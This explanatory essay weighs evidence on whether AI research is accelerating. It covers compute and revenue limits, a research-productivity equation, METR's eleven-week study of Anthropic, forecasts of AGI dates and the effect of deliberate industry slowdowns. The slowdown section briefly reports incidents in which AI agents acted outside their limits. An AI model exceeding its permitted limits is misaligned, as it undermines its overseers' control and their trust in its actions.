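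Spending on compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. A budget of $100 billion that tripled every year would pass $8 trillion in four years, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. How soon the growth slows depends on revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. He asks what will happen once Anthropic earns most of the industry's revenue. If it keeps to its longer-term trend of about tenfold growth a year, money for AI as a whole will grow faster than before. But if it can no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI, its growth may fall to OpenAI's rate.

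Developers also can't always buy more power or data immediately. Data centres need chips, grid connections and generating capacity, which take years to build. Human-written text is limited, although developers can generate unlimited practice material for tasks that a program can check.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning has a firmer limit, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose a developer's total compute triples every year. If the share for reinforcement learning rises from 4% to 40% in one year, compute for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. If the share rises to 60% the next year, that compute grows 4.5-fold. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which is why *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow. Toby Ord's argument that recent gains came mainly from more computation at answer time also suggests a slowdown, because each further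 gain of that kind makes every answer more expensive.

Outsiders have closely examined only one company, Anthropic, and have found little sign of these limits so far. In November 2026 METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithms would stop progress there within 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding also covers only the following year, and the financial limit may be several years away. Continued fast progress after the share for reinforcement learning had stopped rising would be good evidence against the prediction in *METR Time Horizons*. Outsiders can't check whether the share has stopped rising, because Anthropic and its competitors don't publish it.

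### When AI research speeds up AI research

Acceleration becomes possible if better AI systems make researchers more productive and the researchers then build better systems sooner. Economists describe research with equations that relate progress to its inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

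L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour by people and AI systems, and C is the compute available for experiments. Research needs both, because researchers use compute to find out which of their ideas work. If compute stays the same, doubling the pace of research takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

A second effect works against acceleration. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. If A is the quality of AI software and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find, the growth rate of A is

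g = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45 × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the amount of useful labour they supply rises in proportion to A. If compute for experiments is fixed, this becomes

g ∝ A^(0.55 − β)

Growth accelerates if β is below 0.55, stays exponential if it equals 0.55, and slows if it is higher. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes 10% less time than the last, as in the bottom row of the first table. With β at 0.7, each doubling takes 11% longer. If compute for experiments also grows in proportion to A, growth accelerates whenever β is below 1, which is a much easier condition to meet.

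With β below the threshold, the equation gives infinite growth at a definite date, which can't happen. The equation leaves out limits that would prevent this, such as the time that long training runs take. It also assumes that people no longer do any necessary part of the work. If they still have to do a fifth of it at their old speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, no matter how quickly AI systems do the rest.

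Acceleration and runaway self-improvement differ mainly in how much human work AI systems must take over. Useful assistants are enough to speed up research, but each further speed-up depends on handing over more of the work people still do. If AI systems took over the choice of research directions and the pace kept rising, that would be evidence for a runaway. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate while AI systems took on most of the work, that would be evidence against one, because it would mean either that the remaining human work limits the pace or that β is high.

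### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

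METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and the result depended on which models METR included.

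| Basis of the comparison | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR's overall judgment is "around twice" the old rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

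Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also notes that its estimate could be off because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to normal, which would support Naam's view that the company was catching up with its competitors.

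METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. By this account, people still run the research and AI mostly assists them. AI systems could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

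The 80% is a judgment, which can be compared with other evidence on how much AI helps researchers. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. Anthropic also stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and others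 at METR disagree with him.

Greenblatt's equation puts these figures on one scale. With compute held constant, they imply the following:

| Evidence | Productivity of research labour | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's lower bound | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% of METR's acceleration | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Staff polls | 12 times | 3.9 times |

METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Kwa's, and it doesn't depend on the staff polls being accurate. The agreement is only rough support, since the exponents are uncertain and Kwa's assumption about code quality may be wrong.

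The whole study has two further limits. The AECI measures well-specified tasks, mostly with answers that are easy to check, so other kinds of progress could be slower. Most people also can't check the conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help to estimate β.

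METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

Three of the unreleased models behind the estimate finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a step up at Mythos. Outsiders will be able to test whether METR is right once Anthropic releases these models or others as capable. If it is, public scores should rise well above the old trend. If they don't, steady growth will be the better description.

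### What Anthropic and its critics answered

Anthropic broadly accepted the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

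This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods. It is a weaker argument for withholding summary figures, such as total compute for experiments, because competitors would learn less from them and outsiders could use them to compare explanations. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and it has an interest in appearing fast and careful.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration under way.

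The main rival explanation, from Imas and Garicano, is that growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the speed-up. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also use compute for experiments before a large training run and can hire more people.

Tadepalli explains how the two accounts could both be true. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's equation, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half.

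Whether the extra compute counts as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition, since by this account Anthropic bought it because AI had made it more useful. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because AI labour can multiply as fast as the software improves, while compute for experiments requires chips and power. If nearly half of the effect depends on compute, a shortage would weaken the feedback even if the models kept improving. Tadepalli argues from an incentive and doesn't have Anthropic's figures, so his result shows only that the 80% could be much too high.

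The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic more likely than not, with AI help as one important cause. It doesn't establish a doubling, and it has little bearing on other developers. It is much weaker evidence for a runaway, because we would expect good assistants to produce a single increase in pace, measured over one year, even if each further gain will be harder.

### Dates and what they refer to

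Forecasters often predict dates for different events, so their dates can be decades apart even when they agree about the technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several definitions. Sarma and colleagues define it mainly as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. The survey dates in the table are for more demanding events.

| Source of the date | Date | Event |
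|---|---|---|
| Todd, extending Anthropic's data | mid-2027 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research |
| Todd, extending Anthropic's data | end of 2027 | that research is plausibly close to fully automated |
| OpenAI's target | March 2028 | an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment |
| *METR Time Horizons*, median | about 2029 | AGI |
| Prediction markets and models based on compute | 2030s | AGI |
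| Survey of AI researchers, median | 2047 | machines outperform people at every task |
| The same survey, median | 2116 | full automation of labour |

The earliest dates rest on the least data, just two figures from Anthropic for the share of research that Claude leads, which was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the first figure is treated as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027, so the choice of curve moves the 90% date by about ten months. Even at 90%, people would still do an important part of the work, because Claude leads research only under human supervision.

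Zvi goes further than Todd and writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is possibly less than a year away, meaning that AI systems would build their successors without people. He thinks progress is several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. But besides faster benchmark gains, that scenario requires AI systems to choose research directions well, and agents have so far done much worse at that than at engineering.

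Researchers answered the survey in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and their date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Estimates that change so much in one year don't deserve much weight as forecasts of a particular date, but the direction of the change is informative. Sarma and colleagues found the same movement towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute.

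Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. One reason is that they disagree about how far results on checkable tasks carry over to other work. People who expect them to carry over can treat METR's time horizon as a measure of progress towards AGI, while those who don't can accept all of METR's data and still expect humans to be doing most research in 2035.

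Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect late dates would have to revise their assumptions if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Forecasters who expect early dates need a comparable test. If AI systems still could not complete such projects by the end of 2028, despite rising benchmark scores, early forecasts like Todd's would have been wrong and later ones would become more credible.

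### The effect of deliberate slowdowns

All these forecasts assume that developers go about as fast as they can, which became less certain in 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

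A short pause would delay progress without changing its long-run rate. In the example with doublings every 3.6 months, a three-month halt would leave the horizon at about 225 hours after a year instead of 400. If growth then resumed at the old pace, the horizon would reach 400 hours three months late. If each doubling instead took twice as long, the effect would be larger and more lasting, because the horizon would fall further behind the original trend every year.

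The effect of a slowdown also depends on what developers slow down. A company that stops training new models can keep using its existing ones for research, so it may have better algorithms ready when training resumes. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict compute for research and development, which would limit experiments. Under Greenblatt's equation, halving that compute would slow software progress by about 27%, and AI systems that made researchers 1.8 times as productive would cancel the reduction.

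A slowdown would make the other trajectories harder to tell apart. If public scores flattened in 2027, the cause could be a technical limit, a shortage of money or electricity, or a decision to hold models back. If developers were holding models back, they would still be able to make progress, and it could resume quickly if one of them stopped cooperating. Companies also keep unreleased models for internal use, so public scores could stay flat while internal models improved quickly. To distinguish these cases, outsiders would need regular access to internal scores and compute figures like those METR had for eleven weeks.
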